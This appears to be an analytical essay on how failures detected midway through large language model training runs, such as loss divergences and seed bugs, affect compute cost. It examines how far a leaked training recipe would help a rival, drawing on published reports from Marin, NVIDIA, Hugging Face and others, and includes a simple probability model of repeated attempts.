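Changing a run midway can take little extra compute. Marin added QK-norm to its 32B model after training on 2.68 trillion tokens, 42 per cent of the eventual total, and kept the existing weights rather than starting over. The team used about 20 billion tokens on repairs that failed and needed about 10 billion more for the loss to recover. Together these came to half a per cent of the run.

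NVIDIA describes two changes made midway through training in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a model with 550 billion weights. The loss first diverged at about 8 trillion tokens. To speed up training, the engineers had switched some of the gradient sums for the output layer from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16. The model was also learning to predict tokens further ahead. Because that task counted for little in the total loss, its contributions to the gradient sums were small, and the less precise sums dropped them. The engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint and restored the 32-bit sums.

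The loss diverged again at about 16 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA never found out why. Its engineers suspected the 4-bit arithmetic used in much of the model, but a test run from a saved checkpoint also diverged in 16-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA went back to about 15 trillion tokens and lowered the learning rate from there. This helped, so it cut the planned length of the run to 20 trillion tokens. A rival with the final recipe would get both repairs without understanding the second fault, but it might meet that fault again if it trained for longer.

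Hugging Face could not fix SmolLM3 by returning to an earlier checkpoint, because every checkpoint had been trained with the seed bug. Its decision to start over was still a judgement, since nobody trained the faulty model to the end to see how good it would have been.

### Why the time of detection decides the cost

If a fault spoils a run from the beginning, the team loses all the training it does before noticing. The SmolLM3 team lost 1 trillion of 11 trillion tokens, or 9 per cent of a run. Hugging Face reports that the reset, including debugging, took 46,080 chip-hours, which is 17 per cent of the 276,480 used for the main run. If the team had noticed the fault only at the end, it would have had to repeat the entire main run.

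A team needs to act on warning signs during training, not just notice them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model designed to let people read and adjust the concepts it uses. About halfway through training, its scores on two standard tests began to fall. Later, a measure of how well it kept concepts apart got sharply worse, and a late checkpoint was weak at mathematics and code and hard to steer. Most other measurements looked healthy. The developers expected some of the problems to go away, so they continued to the planned 1.2 trillion tokens and looked for causes afterwards. They found four, including too little mathematics and code in the training text, which they could probably have corrected midway.

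Waiting is sometimes right, though. Early in the stage after pretraining, the 3.7B model in *K2-Horizon* dropped by about 28 percentage points on a knowledge test and 15 on a mathematics test, with no spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested, so a team that reacted to the drop might have rolled back unnecessarily. Waiting for one more checkpoint takes little compute and helps distinguish a passing drop from a lasting one, but waiting until the end can waste the whole run.

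A team that has kept older checkpoints may not have to restart a run when a fault appears late. The output-layer drift that Chen and colleagues studied can ruin a run after most of the computing is done, but it does no harm until rounding errors build up. Engineers could in principle return to an earlier checkpoint, subtract the drift from the output layer and continue with z-loss. This is only a guess, because Chen and colleagues tested their remedies as protection during training, not to rescue a failing run.

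### A model of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt fails with probability p, always after a fraction f of the run, and that failures are independent. On average there are p / (1 − p) failed attempts before the first success, and each uses f of a run, so

expected compute = 1 + f × p / (1 − p) runs

A rival with enough compute for B runs has to reserve one full run for the attempt that succeeds. The rest pays for k failures, where k is (B − 1) / f rounded down:

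chance of finishing = 1 − p^(k+1)

The table uses p = 0.5. This is an illustration, not an estimate, since developers seldom publish their abandoned runs.

| Point at which failures show up (f) | Expected compute | Chance with compute for 1 run | For 1.5 runs | For 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the run | 1.1 runs | 50% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 50% of the run | 1.5 runs | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
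| The end of the run | 2 runs | 50% | 50% | 75% |

The chance of first-attempt success is 50 per cent in every case, because money for a second attempt does not improve the first. Early detection doesn't help a rival with compute for exactly one run, since it would not have enough left to start over. But if failures show up after 9 per cent of the run, as SmolLM3's did, a rival with compute for 1.09 runs can restart once, which raises its chance of finishing from 50 to 75 per cent.

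In the earlier model of skill and documents, the weaker team succeeded about 35 per cent of the time with good documents, so p, the chance that an attempt fails, is 0.65. If its failures show up halfway through a run, the team needs 1.9 runs' worth of compute on average to finish. Compute for two full runs is enough for three attempts, which give it about a 73 per cent chance of finishing. The stronger team, with p at 0.1, needs less than 1.1 runs' worth on average.

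Some failures are random. When Zhang and colleagues trained four models on noisy data, changing only the random seed, two diverged and two did not. But Hugging Face's seed bug would have spoiled every new attempt until somebody found it, so a team that cannot diagnose its failures will do worse than the formula predicts. A team that learns from each failure will do better, because p falls from one attempt to the next.

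The formula also leaves out repairs. Marin's and NVIDIA's divergences would have counted as failed attempts if the teams had been unable to save their runs, so part of an engineer's skill is limiting how much a failure costs. The formula counts a run with an undetected bug as a success if it finishes, even if the resulting model is mediocre.

### What a leaked recipe saves

Final training runs account for a small share of developers' spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that share for three companies. The last column is the product of their figures and covers all the models a company released in roughly a year.

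| Company | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Amount on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The estimates are rough. A single video model accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's spending on final runs, and without that family of models, final runs fall to about 12 per cent of the company's spending. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 is also only part of what the model cost to develop, because it excludes earlier research and experiments.

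Denain and Wu infer that a competitor who learns what works could match the result "for a fraction of the original cost". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly warn that leaks could erase advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other research computing for every dollar it spent on final runs. If a rival with the recipe and the same $10.40 had to repeat a fifth of that other work, it would spend about $1.90 on experiments and a dollar on the final run. The remaining $7.50 would cover seven failed final runs, so the money saved through a leak could pay for the extra attempts that an inexperienced rival would need.

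The figure of one fifth is invented, and the true saving may be smaller. The $9.40 includes basic research, models that OpenAI never released and the generation of synthetic training text. Some of this was unrelated to the models in question, so the rival would not have needed it anyway. The rival would also have to generate the synthetic text again if the leak did not include it. Epoch AI, which published the OpenAI estimate, also excludes from the final runs the "derisking runs" that developers use to prepare for them. A rival with a different cluster would have to do many of those itself.

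If copying the leaders saves so much, companies behind the frontier should already spend a larger share on final runs. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and they draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

SmolLM3 may be a better guide to what a rival would spend. Hugging Face used 115,200 chip-hours on planned experiments, about 42% of what the main run used. The figure was that low partly because the team started from a Llama-style design and its own recipe for SmolLM2. But the model was small, and the figure excludes what the team had already spent learning to train its earlier models.

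### How far rehearsal helps

The rival can lower p itself by testing choices on smaller models. For the flagship of *K2-Horizon*, the team planned a batch of 67 million tokens, close to DeepSeek-V3's. It then trained small models, some with a scaled-down version of that batch and others with about half as much. The smaller batch lowered training loss by 2.7 to 5.1 per cent at all three model sizes, so the team halved the planned batch. On held-out text, the gain was about 1 per cent at best, and at one size the result was very slightly worse. Even careful tests may give a team only weak evidence for its choice.

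Rehearsal can also tell a team what loss to expect. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 Marin announced a predicted loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion weights before training it, and that the finished model had a lower loss than predicted. The K2 team divided the loss of each of four models, from 3.7 billion to 36 billion weights, by that model's final loss, and the resulting curves nearly coincided. A rival could use a small model's curve to judge whether a large run was falling behind. But SmolLM3's trial models had the same seed bug as the full run, so a forecast based on them would have made the full run look normal.

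Loss is also easier to predict than stability. Marin's 32B run, for example, spiked after smooth trials. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* with most of the settings from Super, a smaller model in the same family. In Super's early layers, the size of the signal passing through the model grew, shrank and then settled. In Ultra, it began rising again at about 7.5 trillion tokens and spiked at about 11 trillion, long before the second divergence. NVIDIA does not know whether this caused the trouble, but either way the team could not have predicted Ultra's behavior from Super's run.

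Arcee, an American start-up, had the same experience with Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion weights. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), Arcee worked up to that size by first training two smaller models, with 6 and 26 billion weights. Each trained on 10 trillion tokens without a loss spike, but the router was unstable in the first runs of the large model.

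The team suspected the rule that balances the experts' workloads. The smaller models had used a standard rule, which raises or lowers an expert's priority by the same amount however far its load is from the average, so the priority can never settle. For the large model the team made the correction proportional to

tanh(2 × (average load − expert's load) / average load)

An expert whose load is 50 per cent below average gets 76 per cent of the largest possible correction, and one 5 per cent below gets 10 per cent. The final run had no loss spikes, though the new rule was only one of several measures. If the earlier runs count as full-scale attempts, this smooth run was not a first-attempt success. Other smooth runs may have had similar false starts that nobody reported.

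Rehearsals can also mislead about data, as the predicted reversal of K2-Horizon's mixtures suggests. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) identifies one reason. Suppose a source has 100 billion tokens and makes up 10 per cent of the mixture. A rehearsal on 100 billion tokens uses a tenth of the source once, while a full run on 10 trillion tokens goes through the whole source ten times. The rehearsal can therefore make a small, good source look better than it will be in the full run.

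The remedy is to make the trials repeat the data as the full run would, but trials of a single length were not enough. For a model with 757 million weights and three data sources, they led to an estimate of 85 per cent web text when the best share was 65 per cent. Adding trials of a second length gave the correct share. These models are still far smaller than a frontier model, and the differences in loss between mixtures were small.

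Hugging Face's engineers sensibly treat good and bad results from small models differently. If a change hurts a small model, they confidently rule it out for a large one, but if it helps, they want a longer trial before they trust it. A rival with a proven recipe has less need to try changes, so it should use trial runs mainly to test its own cluster and its copy of the code.

### Who can afford a failed first attempt

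OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The amount it spent on all its final training runs in 2024 is about 1 per cent of that. Today's runs probably cost more, but a rival with a budget anywhere near that size could afford several failed runs. A government that gave a stolen recipe to one of its leading companies could probably pay for them too.

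Smaller developers can also survive a failure at their usual scale. If Z.ai had had to repeat every final run in its estimate, it would have spent another $27 million on top of $216 million. It could have covered that cost by cutting experiments, which a leaked recipe would have made less necessary.

Copying a much larger competitor is harder. Z.ai's entire research computing budget was less than half of what OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024. Epoch AI points out that companies with small runs can take more technical risks because a failed run costs them less. A small company loses this advantage if it tries to copy a frontier model at full size.

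Time can be as scarce as money. Sirovatka and colleagues prioritized stability in Trinity because they had limited time and compute. Hugging Face chose a quick fix for its data shuffling partly because its cluster reservation had already started. A rival that had rented chips for three months, or had to hide its work on a small cluster, would face the same constraints.

Whether the recipe works without its authors' help matters most to a rival with compute for little more than one training run. If that rival has to start over, it ends up with no model, so its success depends on whether its engineers can catch a fault while they can still repair it. A richer rival that makes the same mistake can run the training again and get its model some months late.
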